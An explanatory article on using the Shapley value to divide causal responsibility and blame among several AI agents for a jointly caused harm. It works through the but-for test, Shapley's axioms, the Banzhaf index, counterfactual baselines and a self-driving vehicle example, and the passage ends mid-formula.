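# Shapley-value allocation of blame among AI agents for a jointly caused harm

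## Why a harm caused by several AI agents is hard to divide

The Shapley value is a rule for dividing a total among the parties who jointly produced it. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 as part of cooperative game theory, the mathematical study of what groups can bring about together and how their members might split the result. *Shapley Value* (Hart, 2008) describes it as a central concept of that field, with applications in economics and politics. The total can be a profit, a bill, or a harm caused by AI agents. For a harm, the rule assigns each agent the average of what it adds to the harm over all the orders in which the agents could be added one by one. Dividing a harm among several agents requires some rule of this kind because the ordinary question, whether the harm would have happened without a given agent, fails even with two agents.

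### How several agents come to act together

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal with little human supervision. A model (today usually a language model) makes the decisions, and the software around it lets it act on other systems, for example by running code, sending a message or paying an invoice. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reported that speakers at a Congressional Internet Caucus panel used much the same definition. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a legal paper, contrasts agents with earlier generative AI, which commentators could treat as a tool whose harms depended on its user.

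Agents often come to share a task through delegation. Srinivasan, in a 2026 post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, describes the usual design, in which a primary agent breaks a user's request into subtasks and hands these to specialised agents, which different companies may have built. The primary agent picks its helpers while it works, so no human chose the combination. In a pipeline, the agents run in a fixed order, each working on the output of the one before. Agents can also meet without sharing a task. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) mentions proposals for virtual economies in which large numbers of agents would coordinate, and self-driving cars from rival makers already share roads. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counts about 1,200 agents in a single incident, the July 2026 attack on the software platform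 Hugging Face.

Blame for a harm caused by several AI agents is hard to divide, partly because evidence is missing. Srinivasan points out that a court has no basis for apportioning fault without a record of the instructions and data passed at each handoff between agents. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) adds that when agents trigger one another's behaviour, responsibility spreads over owners, users and designers. Even someone who knew exactly what every agent did, and what would have happened had any of them acted otherwise, would still have to decide how to divide the harm.

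### Would the harm have happened without this agent?

Lawyers use the but-for test, under which an act is a cause of a harm if the harm would not have occurred without the act. The test works well when there is a single wrongdoer, and the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the act also measures that wrongdoer's contribution.

Suppose a company uses two purchasing agents from different vendors. Agent A places orders and agent B pays for them. A places a wrong order, B pays without checking, and the company loses $100,000. The loss requires both faults, because a careful B would have cancelled the wrong order for free, and paying for a correct order without checking does no damage. Without A's fault the company would have lost nothing, so A accounts for the full $100,000. By the same reasoning, so does B. Both answers are correct, but they add up to $200,000,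 twice the actual loss.

The test can also fail in the opposite direction. Suppose A and B independently publish the company's confidential price list at the same moment, and either publication alone would have cost the company the full 100. Without A's act, the loss would still be 100, so A accounts for 0 on this test. The same is true of B, so none of the 100 is attributed to either agent.

The standard form of the purchasing example is more realistic and lies between these extremes. Cancelling a wrong order costs 20, so A's fault costs 20 even when B is careful. B's fault alone costs 0, and both faults together cost 100.

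| Case | A's fault alone | B's fault alone | Both faults | But-for amount, A | But-for amount, B | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The loss requires both faults | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Either fault suffices | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Purchasing example | 20 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 80 | 180 |

Rescaling the test's answers to add up to 100 gives a sensible 50 each when the loss requires both faults, but it cannot work when either fault suffices, because both answers are then zero. Measuring the loss each agent would have caused alone has the opposite problem. It gives 0 and 0 when the loss requires both faults, and 100 and 100 when either suffices. In the purchasing example it gives 20 for A and 0 for B, which leaves the disputed 80 unassigned. That 80 comes from the combination of the two faults, and no fact about either agent alone settles who is responsible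 for it.

This problem arose in tort law, the law of compensation for wrongful harm, long before it arose in software. *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) starts from the best-known case, in which two people separately light fires that merge and burn down a house. If each fire could have destroyed the house alone, the but-for test exonerates both people, because removing either fire would not have saved the house. In a three-party example, firms pour 50, 30 and 30 units of a chemical into a salmon pond, where anything above 75 units kills the fish. Without the 50 units the fish would have lived, but without either 30 they would still have died (50 + 30 = 80). The but-for test therefore puts the whole loss on the firm that poured 50, although that amount alone would not have killed any fish. Rescaling the shares to add up to the full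 loss would not change this result, because they already do.

Under an improved test that legal scholars call NESS, an act is a cause if it is a *necessary element of a sufficient set* of conditions. The test handles the fires, since each fire is a sufficient set by itself, and it identifies all three polluters as causes. But it gives little information about how much each cause contributed, which is needed to divide the damages. Ferey and Dehez illustrate this with a bridge that collapses under a load of 16 units or more. A train weighs 10 units, and three people have left weights of 6, 3 and 3 units on the bridge. The weight of 6 is enough to bring the bridge down under the train, while the weights of 3 are enough only together. NESS counts all three people as causes but does not quantify this difference.

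The but-for test works less well as groups grow. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, consider 100 fishermen on a lake where the fish die out if at least 10 fishermen overfish. Each fisherman expects at least 10 others to overfish, correctly concludes that his own catch will make no difference, and overfishes too. A measure applied to one agent at a time therefore gives every fisherman a degree of blameworthiness close to 0, even though the fishermen as a group plainly caused the outcome. A hundred web-scraping agents that together overload a server would be in the same position.

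### Players, coalitions and the harm function

The but-for test compares what happened with one imagined alternative for each agent. Cooperative game theory provides terms for describing all the alternatives together, and Shapley-value allocation depends on those terms.

The *players* are the parties among whom someone wants to divide the harm, here usually AI agents, and $N$ is the set of all players. Including a party as a player doesn't imply that it is to blame. Ferey and Dehez imagine adding to a case about a car pushed off a mountain a man called Smith, who was speeding on a distant highway at the time. Smith can be a player even though he had no effect on the harm.

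A *coalition* $S$ is any subset of the players, including the empty set $\emptyset$ and the full set $N$. Its members need not have agreed to anything, so two cars whose software has never exchanged a message are a coalition.

The *harm function* $v(S)$ is the harm that results when the agents in $S$ act as they actually did and all the others are at their *baseline*. The baseline is what one assumes an agent does when one leaves it out of a coalition. In the purchasing example the baseline for A is a correct order and the baseline for B is a careful check, which gives

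$$v(\emptyset)=0,\quad v(\{A\})=20,\quad v(\{B\})=0,\quad v(\{A,B\})=100.$$

A different baseline would give different numbers. If leaving A out meant that A ordered nothing, the company might run short of goods, and then $v(\emptyset)$ would no longer be 0.

Only the last of these four values describes something that happened. Ferey and Dehez make the same point about tort cases in general, where $v(N)$ is the actual damage and the value for any smaller coalition is a counterfactual that somebody has to estimate. With $n$ players there are $2^n$ coalitions, so three agents require eight values and ten agents require 1,024.

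The amount to divide is the *attributable harm*, $v(N)-v(\emptyset)$. If the company lost 110 in total, but a price rise would have cost it 10 whatever its agents did, then $v(N)=110$, $v(\emptyset)=10$, and the agents have 100 to share. Ferey and Dehez avoid the subtraction by setting to zero the harm that occurs in the normal course of events, when no player acts wrongfully.

Last comes the *marginal contribution* of agent $i$ to a coalition $S$ that does not yet contain it:

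$$v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S).$$

The but-for test uses only one of each agent's contributions, the contribution to the coalition of all the other agents, $v(N)-v(N\setminus\{i\})$. Asking how much harm an agent would have caused alone also uses only one, the contribution to the empty coalition. An agent can have a but-for amount of 0 and still make a large contribution to some smaller coalition, as both fire-setters do. Ferey and Dehez can therefore hold that a person contributed to a harm without having been necessary for it.

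Adding the agents one at a time removes the double counting. In the purchasing example, the harm is 0 when neither agent is at fault. Adding A first raises it to 20, and then adding B raises it to 100, so A contributes 20 and B contributes 80. In the other order, B contributes 0 and A contributes 100. Either way the contributions sum to 100, because each begins where the previous one stopped. The *Shapley share* is an agent's average contribution over the orders, which is 60 for A and 40 for B. In the two extreme cases of the table, it is 50 each. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described the value as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". Nothing so far shows that all the orders should count equally, and it is not obvious that they should when the agents act one after another.

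### Causal share, blame and liability

The 60 and the 40 are *causal shares*, which measure how much each agent contributed to the harm, given the harm function. *Blame* is how far an agent deserves reproach for the harm, and *liability* is how much somebody must pay for it. In everyday speech, "responsibility" can mean any of the three, but they can differ even in the purchasing example.

If A orders the wrong goods because it misread a smudged catalogue, the losses are the same as if it had placed the order knowing it was wrong. The causal shares are therefore the same too, yet hardly anyone would blame A equally in both cases (if software can deserve blame at all). Friedenberg and Halpern build on a definition in which blameworthiness depends on what an agent believed about its power to change the outcome and on what it would have had to give up to act differently. For example, we do not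 blame a person who could have prevented a harm only by giving up his life, even though he made a causal difference. They add that their notion matches only one of the ways people use the word "blameworthiness".

Liability falls on companies and people. Aaron Rieke, a former Federal Trade Commission official whom Keith quotes, said, "The lawyers aren’t coming for the model; they’re coming for your company". A negligence claim generally requires a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable precautions, a legally recognised injury and a causal link, so a positive causal share is not enough on its own. A wrongdoer's payment can also differ from its causal share. Under joint and several liability, a victim can collect the full amount from any one wrongdoer, who must then recover the others' parts from them. If a court applied that rule to the purchasing example, B's vendor might have to pay all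 100 and then pursue A's vendor for 60, assuming the two split the loss by causal share. If A's vendor were bankrupt, B's vendor would bear the whole loss.

The law has not settled how to treat groups of agents. In *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, Rossini (2026) sees essential gaps in liability, especially for model developers. Legal experts cited in *AI is going rogue. Who should be held responsible?* (2026), a New York Times report republished by The Indian Express, say courts have largely yet to confront the problem. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Srinivasan objects that this does not settle cases where the systems of three companies interact. She says legislators could fill the gap with joint and several liability, proportional fault, or a presumption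 against the developer of the delegating agent. Proportional fault requires a numerical share for each party from the start, while joint and several liability requires one once the company that paid seeks reimbursement from the others.

Shapley devised his rule in 1953 to divide the gains of players who do better together than apart, and by the late 1970s others were using it to share the costs of common resources. Dehez and Ferey, in *How to Share Joint Liability* (2013), applied it to tort law, with $v$ as the damage that each group of wrongdoers could have caused, and distinguished two bases for apportioning that damage, causation and degree of misconduct. In *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (2016), they argued that a weighted form of the rule reproduces the two steps that the American Law Institute recommends to courts, which apportion damages first by causation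 and then by responsibility. In 2019, Friedenberg and Halpern applied the rule to a group's degree of blameworthiness instead of money. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021), applied it to agents that make many decisions in a changing environment, where $v$ measures how much better a group could have done. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses it for systems with uncertain outcomes, and also examines how agents should choose their strategies if they weigh the responsibility they may incur against their expected rewards.

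## The four axioms and the one rule that satisfies them

In the purchasing example, averaging over all the orders gives A 60 and B 40. Someone who preferred 50 each, or who wanted to count A first because it acted first, could ask why we should use that average. In *A Value for n-Person Games* (1953), Shapley listed a few conditions, or axioms, that a division ought to meet, and proved that the averaging rule is the only one that meets them all. Anyone who accepts the harm function but wants a different split therefore has to reject at least one axiom.

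*The Shapley value*, a textbook chapter by Maschler, Solan and Zamir, lists four axioms: efficiency, symmetry, null player and additivity. Shapley counted three, because his version of efficiency also covered players who make no difference.

### What each axiom requires when the total is a harm

Write $\varphi_i(v)$ for the share that a rule gives agent $i$ when the harm function is $v$. *Efficiency* requires the shares to add up to the attributable harm:

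$$\sum_{i\in N}\varphi_i(v)=v(N)-v(\emptyset).$$

The name "efficiency" comes from economics, where leaving part of a gain undistributed is wasteful. For a harm, it means only that every dollar of the loss goes to exactly one agent. In the purchasing example, the but-for amounts violate efficiency because they add up to 180, and the amounts each agent would have caused alone violate it because they add up to 20.

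Efficiency applies only to the full group. A's share of 60 is larger than the 20 that A would have caused alone, and no axiom forbids this. Friedenberg and Halpern reject an efficiency axiom for subgroups. A few fishermen who could not have saved the lake by themselves have a low degree of blameworthiness as a subgroup, but their individual shares of the whole fleet's blame need not add up to that amount.

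*Symmetry* concerns two agents $i$ and $j$ that are interchangeable, which means that adding either one to a coalition has the same effect on the harm. It requires equal shares for them:

$$\text{if } v(S\cup\{i\})=v(S\cup\{j\}) \text{ for every } S\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\},\ \text{ then } \varphi_i(v)=\varphi_j(v).$$

An agent's share may therefore depend only on its effect on the harm. Its vendor, its price, and whether its fault was sabotage or a slip are all irrelevant. Ignoring whether the fault was deliberate suits causal shares better than it suits blame. Friedenberg and Halpern instead require that renaming the agents leave their blameworthiness unchanged, which implies the version above. If A and B are interchangeable, swapping their names leaves the harm function unchanged, so A's share must equal B's.

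The *null player* axiom gives nothing to an agent that never changes the harm:

$$\text{if } v(S\cup\{i\})=v(S) \text{ for every } S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\},\ \text{ then } \varphi_i(v)=0.$$

An agent is a null player only if it adds no harm to any group of the other agents. Neither of the two fire-setters is a null player, because each fire alone would have destroyed the house, even though each made no difference given the other. Smith, the driver on the distant highway, is a null player.

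*Fairness in Coalitional Games* (Endriss, 2025) and *Cooperative Games Lecture 7* (Airiau) use a broader version of the axiom. They define a dummy player as one that adds the same amount $v(\{i\})$ to every coalition it joins, and they require its share to be exactly that amount. If a fourth agent had deleted a file worth 5, and the deletion was unrelated to the order or the payment, that agent would get 5 and no part of the purchasing loss.

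*Additivity* concerns harms that come in separate parts:

$$\varphi_i(v+w)=\varphi_i(v)+\varphi_i(w).$$

Suppose the wrong order also exposed customer data, and this second harm has its own harm function $w$. A court could divide the purchasing loss and the data loss separately, or it could add them and divide the sum. Additivity requires each agent's total share to be the same either way, so no vendor can gain by asking the court to split or merge claims.

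Endriss finds the normative case for the other three axioms convincing but remarks that some people may disagree with additivity. Additivity excludes some rules that a lawyer might consider sensible, such as one that excuses anyone responsible for less than 10 percent of a claim. Under that rule, an agent responsible for 5 out of 100 on one claim and 40 out of 100 on another pays 40 if the court hears the claims separately. If the court merges them, the agent is responsible for 45 out of 200, which is above 10 percent, so it pays 45.

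Additivity also requires a common unit. Shapley pointed out in 1967 that a single number $v(S)$ makes sense only if the players measure their gains on the same scale and can transfer them freely. When a third party suffers the harm, we must instead assume that lost money, leaked records and hours of downtime can all be priced in the same currency.

### The formula

The rule that satisfies all four axioms is

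$$\varphi_i(v)=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr],$$

where $|S|$ is the number of agents in $S$ and $n$ is the number of all players. The bracket is agent $i$'s marginal contribution to $S$. The fraction in front of it is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. Those members can come in $|S|!$ different orders, the $n-|S|-1$ agents after $i$ can come in $(n-|S|-1)!$ orders, and there are $n!$ orders altogether. (Friedenberg and Halpern sum over the coalitions that already include the agent, which changes the look of the fraction but none of the results.)

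We can illustrate the formula by adding a third agent, D, to the purchasing example. D only logs the transactions and never changes the harm, so $v(\{A,D\})=20$, $v(\{B,D\})=0$ and $v(\{A,B,D\})=100$. The three agents can be added in six different orders.

| Order | A adds | B adds | D adds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, B, D | 20 | 80 | 0 |
| A, D, B | 20 | 80 | 0 |
| B, A, D | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| B, D, A | 100 | 0 | 0 |
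| D, A, B | 20 | 80 | 0 |
| D, B, A | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 60 | 40 | 0 |

The formula gives A the same 60 in four terms. Nobody comes before A in a third of the orders, only B in a sixth, only D in a sixth, and both in a third:

$$\tfrac13\cdot 20+\tfrac16\cdot 100+\tfrac16\cdot 20+\tfrac13\cdot 100=60.$$

Adding D doesn't change A's and B's shares, and the same is true of adding any null player. An investigator who is unsure whether an agent contributed to the harm can therefore include it without distorting the result, provided the harm function represents that agent's effect correctly.

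### Why no other rule satisfies all four

The average over orders satisfies the axioms. In every order the contributions add up to $v(N)-v(\emptyset)$, so their averages do too. A null player contributes 0 in every order, so its average is 0. If two agents are interchangeable, swapping their places in an order also swaps their contributions, so their averages over all orders are equal. In each order, an agent's contribution under $v+w$ is the sum of its contributions under $v$ and under $w$, which gives additivity.

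To prove that no other rule satisfies the axioms, we break the harm into simple parts. For a group $T$ of agents, let $u_T$ be the harm function that equals 1 if a coalition contains everyone in $T$ and 0 otherwise. The members of $T$ are then all needed to cause a harm of size 1, and together they are sufficient. Airiau calls this function by its standard name, a unanimity game.

Three of the axioms determine how to divide a harm of this kind. Take $c\cdot u_T$, in which the whole group $T$ causes a harm of size $c$:

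1. An agent outside $T$ never changes the harm, so by the null player axiom its share is 0.
2. Any two members of $T$ are interchangeable. If a coalition lacks both, adding just one of them still leaves $T$ incomplete and the harm at 0. By symmetry, all members of $T$ have equal shares.
3. By efficiency the shares add up to $c$, so each member of $T$ gets $c/|T|$.

Next, every harm function is a sum of such parts. (If $v(\emptyset)$ is not 0, subtract it from all the values first, which leaves the marginal contributions unchanged.) Start with the single agents and set $c_{\{i\}}=v(\{i\})$. Then move up through the pairs, the triples and so on, each time giving a group whatever part of its harm the smaller groups inside it have not yet accounted for:

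$$c_T=v(T)-\sum_{R\subsetneq T,\,R\neq\emptyset}c_R.$$

In the purchasing example, $c_{\{A\}}=20$ and $c_{\{B\}}=0$. The pair causes 100, of which A alone accounts for 20, so $c_{\{A,B\}}=100-20-0=80$. Every group that includes D gets 0. The harm function is therefore

$$v=20\,u_{\{A\}}+80\,u_{\{A,B\}}.$$

Additivity finishes the proof, because an agent's share in $v$ must be the sum of its shares in the parts. A gets all of the 20 and half of the 80, which makes 60. B gets the other half of the 80, which makes 40. In general,

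$$\varphi_i(v)=\sum_{T\ni i}\frac{c_T}{|T|}.$$

Any rule that satisfies the four axioms must produce these numbers. The average over orders satisfies the axioms, so it is the only rule that does.

The last formula divides each part of the harm equally among the agents whose joint action that part required, without using orders. The original formula counts all orders equally because symmetry requires it, and the proof does not depend on who acted first. The disputed 80 is now split in half because no difference between the agents in the harm function would justify a smaller share for either.

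All four axioms are needed to single out one rule. The lecture notes *The Shapley value* state that several rules satisfy any three of them. For each axiom dropped, the purchasing example provides a simple alternative rule that satisfies the other three.

| Rule | A | B | D | Sum | Axiom it violates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each agent's but-for amount | 100 | 80 | 0 | 180 | Efficiency |
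| Contributions in the single order A, B, D | 20 | 80 | 0 | 100 | Symmetry |
| Equal shares for everyone | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 100 | Null player |
| Equal shares for everyone except null players | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100 | Additivity |
| Shapley shares | 60 | 40 | 0 | 100 | None |

The but-for test satisfies the symmetry, null player and additivity axioms, even though the blame it assigns adds up to 180. The 50-50 split, probably the most tempting alternative, violates additivity because it gives B half of the 20 that A would have caused even if B had been careful.

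Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, showed that the axioms need to hold only for the games built from $v$ by restricting it to some of the agents and then adding and subtracting the results. Someone who divides one purchasing loss therefore doesn't have to accept additivity for every pair of harms imaginable. The 80 in the purchasing example comes from such a game. The 80 is the whole loss minus the loss that remains when only A can be at fault, and minus the loss (here 0) when only B can be.

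Shapley defined $v(S)$ as what a coalition can win whatever the other players do, whereas a harm function holds the others at their baseline. The theorem applies to both because it concerns only the numbers assigned to coalitions, but for the same reason it cannot show that those numbers are the right ones for an incident.

### Joint necessity, overdetermination and thresholds

If the loss requires both faults, the harm function is $100\,u_{\{A,B\}}$ and each agent gets 50. If either fault suffices, then $v(\{A\})=v(\{B\})=v(\{A,B\})=100$, and the decomposition contains a negative part:

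$$v=100\,u_{\{A\}}+100\,u_{\{B\}}-100\,u_{\{A,B\}}.$$

Each agent first gets 100 for the harm it would have caused alone. The last part then removes the double counting by subtracting 50 from each, which again leaves each with 50.

The two cases agree because the second is the first in reverse. If a loss requires both faults, repairing either one prevents it. The orders so far start with careful agents and add faults one at a time, but one can also start from the actual incident and repair the faults one at a time. In the purchasing example, repairing A first saves 100 and repairing B afterwards saves nothing. Repairing B first saves 80, and repairing A afterwards saves the remaining 20. A's average is still 60 and B's is still 40, because repairing the faults in one order produces the same differences as adding them in the reverse order.

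A company therefore cannot tell from the shares alone what to fix. If two agents have shares of 50 and 50, repairing one may be enough, or it may be necessary to repair both, depending on the harm function.

In a test by Triantafyllou and colleagues, four agents move through a graph, and each chooses the upper or lower level at every step. The group earns a point if at least $m$ of the four choose the lower level and loses a point otherwise. All four always choose the upper level, so the group fails at every step. If the agents switch to the lower level one by one, the $m$-th switch recovers the whole shortfall and the others recover nothing. Each agent is $m$-th in a quarter of the possible orders, so each is assigned a quarter of the shortfall for any $m$ from 1 to 4. If each agent were instead blamed for what it could have recovered alone, all four would bear the full shortfall each when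 $m=1$, and nobody would bear any of it when $m$ is higher.

When a harm depends on a threshold, agents that contribute different amounts can bear different shares of the blame. In the salmon pond, with its limit of 75 units, the firm that poured 50 takes the total over the limit whenever it comes second or third, which happens in four of the six orders. It therefore bears two thirds of the loss, whereas the but-for test assigned it the whole loss, and the two firms that poured 30 bear a sixth each. In the collapsing bridge case, the weight of 6 likewise receives two thirds and each weight of 3 receives a sixth, shares that the NESS test did not determine. These shares aren't proportional to the weights, since the weight of 6 is only half of the 12 units left on the bridge.

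### Young's axiom

Young (1982), in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, reached the same rule with a different set of axioms, and the result appeared in a journal in 1985. He kept efficiency and symmetry but replaced the null player axiom and additivity with a single condition, *strong monotonicity*. It compares the same agent in two games $v$ and $w$:

$$\text{if } v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\ \ge\ w(S\cup\{i\})-w(S)\ \text{ for every } S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\},\ \text{ then } \varphi_i(v)\ge\varphi_i(w).$$

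If an agent's marginal contribution to every coalition is at least as large in one incident as in another, its share must be at least as large in that incident. Suppose that in a second purchasing incident the cancellation fee is 30 instead of 20, while the loss from both faults is still 100. A's contributions change from 20 and 100 to 30 and 100, so its share cannot fall, and it rises to 65. B's contributions change from 0 and 80 to 0 and 70, so its share cannot rise, and it drops to 35.

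Strong monotonicity implies that an agent that makes the same contributions in two games must get the same share in both, because the condition applies in both directions. The null player axiom follows from this. In a game where nobody causes harm, symmetry and efficiency give everyone 0. A null player in any other game contributes nothing, just as it would in the harmless game, so it also gets 0.

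The shares in the purchasing example can be derived without additivity. Removing the part of the harm that A causes alone leaves only $80\,u_{\{A,B\}}$. The contributions of B and D don't change, so neither do their shares. In this smaller game D is a null player and gets 0, while A and B are interchangeable and get 40 each. In the original game, B therefore gets 40, D gets 0, and by efficiency A gets the remaining 60. Young's general proof repeats this step. If an agent is missing from some part of the harm, removing that part leaves the agent's contributions unchanged, so its share is the one already found for the smaller game. Agents that belong to every part are interchangeable and divide what is left equally.

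Friedenberg and Halpern adopted Young's axioms for dividing a group's blameworthiness. Triantafyllou and colleagues also adopted them, under the name contribution monotonicity, and reproved the uniqueness theorem for agents that make decisions over time. The axioms are attractive because people can directly accept or reject the claim that an agent that contributed more to every group's blame ought to bear more of it. Additivity requires them to imagine the sum of two situations, which is odd for blameworthiness. In Friedenberg and Halpern's definition, a group's degree of blameworthiness never exceeds 1, but two such degrees can add up to more than 1, and it is unclear what the sum would measure.

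Young observed that his proof requires only that an agent's share depend only on its own marginal contributions, which Shapley's axioms already imply. If agent $i$ makes the same contributions in $v$ and $w$, it is a null player in $v-w$ and gets 0 there, so additivity gives it equal shares in $v$ and $w$. Young considered his condition much weaker than the two it replaced and only slightly stronger than the null player axiom alone. Rejecting additivity therefore does not by itself avoid the 60-40 split. The 50-50 rule that excludes null players also violates strong monotonicity, because it gives B 50 in the purchasing example and 40 in the game with only the 80, although B's contributions are the same in both.

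The condition concerns an agent's contributions, not the size of the total, and the two can move in opposite directions. In an example by Friedenberg and Halpern, a committee of seven rejects a bill that needed four votes. One member who voted no believes that social pressure from $n$ members would have raised everyone's chance of voting yes by $5n$ percentage points. By her beliefs, the group's degree of blameworthiness is about 0.390 and hers is about 0.073. Another member who voted no holds the same beliefs, except that she expects the pressure to add only $3n$ points. By her beliefs, the group's degree is lower, at 0.317, but her own is slightly higher than the first member's, at 0.079. Friedenberg and Halpern explain that when the group has less effective means of changing the outcome, a particular member's actions can matter more.

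Strong monotonicity also does not guarantee a smaller share of the blame to an agent that performs better. Triantafyllou and colleagues treat that guarantee as a separate property, which the Shapley value lacks.

### The Banzhaf index

The Banzhaf index, which comes from the study of voting power, averages the same marginal contributions with different weights. It counts every coalition of the other agents equally:

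$$\beta_i(v)=\frac{1}{2^{\,n-1}}\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The Banzhaf index is equivalent to tossing a coin for each of the other agents to decide whether it is in the coalition. The Shapley value instead makes every coalition size from 0 to $n-1$ equally likely, and then makes all coalitions of the same size equally likely. With two agents the weights are the same, so the Banzhaf index also gives 60 and 40 in the purchasing example. With ten agents, the coalition of all nine others has a weight of 1/10 under the Shapley value but only 1/512 under the Banzhaf index, because nine coins rarely all land heads.

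The Banzhaf index satisfies symmetry, null player, additivity and strong monotonicity, but it violates efficiency. If a loss of 100 requires the faults of all ten agents, each agent makes a difference only when the other nine are already in the coalition. The Shapley value assigns each agent 10. The Banzhaf index assigns each about 0.2, leaving about 98 of the 100 unassigned. In other games, its amounts add up to more than the harm. Rescaling them to the right total would restore efficiency but violate additivity, because the scaling factor differs from one harm function to the next.

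Triantafyllou and colleagues mention that the index has a weaker property, 2-efficiency. If two agents merge into one player, that player's amount equals the sum of their previous amounts. The Shapley value doesn't have this property in general, which matters when it is unclear whether two copies of a model are one player or two.

In *Value Theory Without Efficiency*, Dubey, Neyman and Weber studied all the rules that satisfy Shapley's axioms other than efficiency. They saw these rules as describing the prospects that different roles in a game offer, and called efficiency a natural requirement when the purpose is fair division. A company could reasonably use the Banzhaf index to find which of its agents is most likely to tip a system into failure when any of the others might or might not malfunction. But a court dividing a $100,000 loss needs an efficient rule, so that the shares add up to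 $100,000.

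## What would have happened without an agent

The axioms determine how to divide a harm once somebody has supplied $v(S)$ for every coalition, and every value except $v(N)$ depends on the baseline. In the purchasing example, the loss of 20 from A's fault alone is based on the assumption that B would otherwise have checked every order. A different assumption about B gives different shares for the same incident.

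### Four baselines

Write $x_i$ for what agent $i$ actually did, $b_i$ for its baseline, and $H$ for the harm that follows from a complete list of everyone's behaviour. The harm function is then

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[H(x_S,\,b_{N\setminus S})\bigr],$$

where $x_S$ is the actual behaviour of the agents in $S$, $b_{N\setminus S}$ is the baseline behaviour of all the others, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over anything left to chance.

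The simplest baseline $b_i$ is to remove the agent, so that it sends no messages and calls no tools. Alternatively, an expert can choose a safe action for the agent's position, such as "check the order", as $b_i$.

An investigator can also give the absent agents their best available policies. A policy is a rule that determines what an agent does in each situation, possibly at random. The agents outside $S$ get whichever policies $\pi$ make the expected harm smallest:

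$$v(S)=\min_{\pi_{N\setminus S}}\mathbb{E}\bigl[H(x_S,\,\pi_{N\setminus S})\bigr].$$

The minimum is over all the absent agents' policies jointly, so an agent's baseline can vary with who else is absent. This always produces a *monotone game*, one in which adding an agent to a coalition never lowers $v$. When an agent joins, its behaviour is fixed to what it actually did, which was already an option while it was absent, so the minimum cannot fall.

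Finally, $b_i$ can be a fresh draw from the agent's own usual behaviour, as in *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), which reruns a step under the same randomised policy. *CausalFlow* (2026) uses a baseline somewhere between a safe action and a best policy. A language model that has seen the failure writes several minimal corrections to one step, and the system reruns everything after that step. The step counts as responsible if any correction leads to success.

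The table applies different baselines to the purchasing example. For the resampling row, we assume that A gets one order in ten wrong and that B checks half of its orders. For the removal row, we assume that goods never arrive unless A orders and B pays, and that going without them costs the company 30. In every row $v(\{A,B\})=100$.

| Baseline | $v(\emptyset)$ | $v(\{A\})$ | $v(\{B\})$ | A's share | B's share | Attributable harm |
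| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A orders correctly, B always checks | 0 | 20 | 0 | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| A orders correctly, B checks half the time | 0 | 60 | 0 | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Resampling for both | 6 | 60 | 10 | 72 | 22 | 94 |
| Removal for both | 30 | 30 | 30 | 35 | 35 | 70 |

In the second row, A's wrong order reaches an agent that checks half the time, so the expected loss is 60, halfway between 20 and 100. A's contributions become 60 and 100, and B's become 0 and 40. More generally, if B's baseline checks with probability $p$, B's share is $40p$ and A's is $100-40p$.

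Each agent behaves the same way in the first two rows. The rows differ only in the standard of care we expect of B. B's vendor would favour the second row and could point out that comparable agents also check only half their orders. A's vendor could reply that it now has to pay for the low standard everyone has come to expect of B. If nobody expected B to check at all, B's share would be 0.

Resampling is the extreme case, because an agent that makes the same mistake every time behaves the same way inside and outside the coalition. It is therefore a null player and bears no blame. This may suit an engineer who wants to know what was unusual about a failed run. But a court would probably not accept habitual carelessness as a defence, so it needs a baseline that describes what the agent should have done, such as Ferey and Dehez's baseline for tort cases, in which no player acts wrongfully.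 Causal shares therefore already contain a judgement about proper conduct, made by whoever chooses the baseline.

### Two vehicles on snow

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, by Mu and Najib, uses the best-policy baseline. In its example, two self-driving vehicles approach an uncontrolled junction on snow. Neither brakes, and they crash. Braking would have failed to stop the first vehicle with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6. The crash would have been avoided if either vehicle had stopped.

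The harm is the probability of a crash, and the vehicles outside a coalition do whatever makes it smallest, which means that they brake:

- If neither vehicle brakes, a crash is certain, so $v(\{1,2\})=1$.
- If only the second brakes, they crash when it slides, so $v(\{1\})=0.6$.
- If only the first brakes, they crash when it slides, so $v(\{2\})=0.2$.
- If both brake, they crash only when both slide, so $v(\emptyset)=0.2\times0.6=0.12$.

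The shares are

$$\varphi_1=\tfrac12(0.6-0.12)+\tfrac12(1-0.2)=0.64,\qquad \varphi_2=\tfrac12(0.2-0.12)+\tfrac12(1-0.6)=0.24.$$

They add up to 0.88, the attributable harm. The remaining 0.12 is the risk the snow would have posed even if both vehicles had been careful.

Both vehicles made the same choice, but the first bears more than twice as much because its brakes were more likely to work. If braking fails with probabilities $f_1$ and $f_2$, the first vehicle's share is

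$$\varphi_1=\tfrac12(1-f_1)(1+f_2),$$

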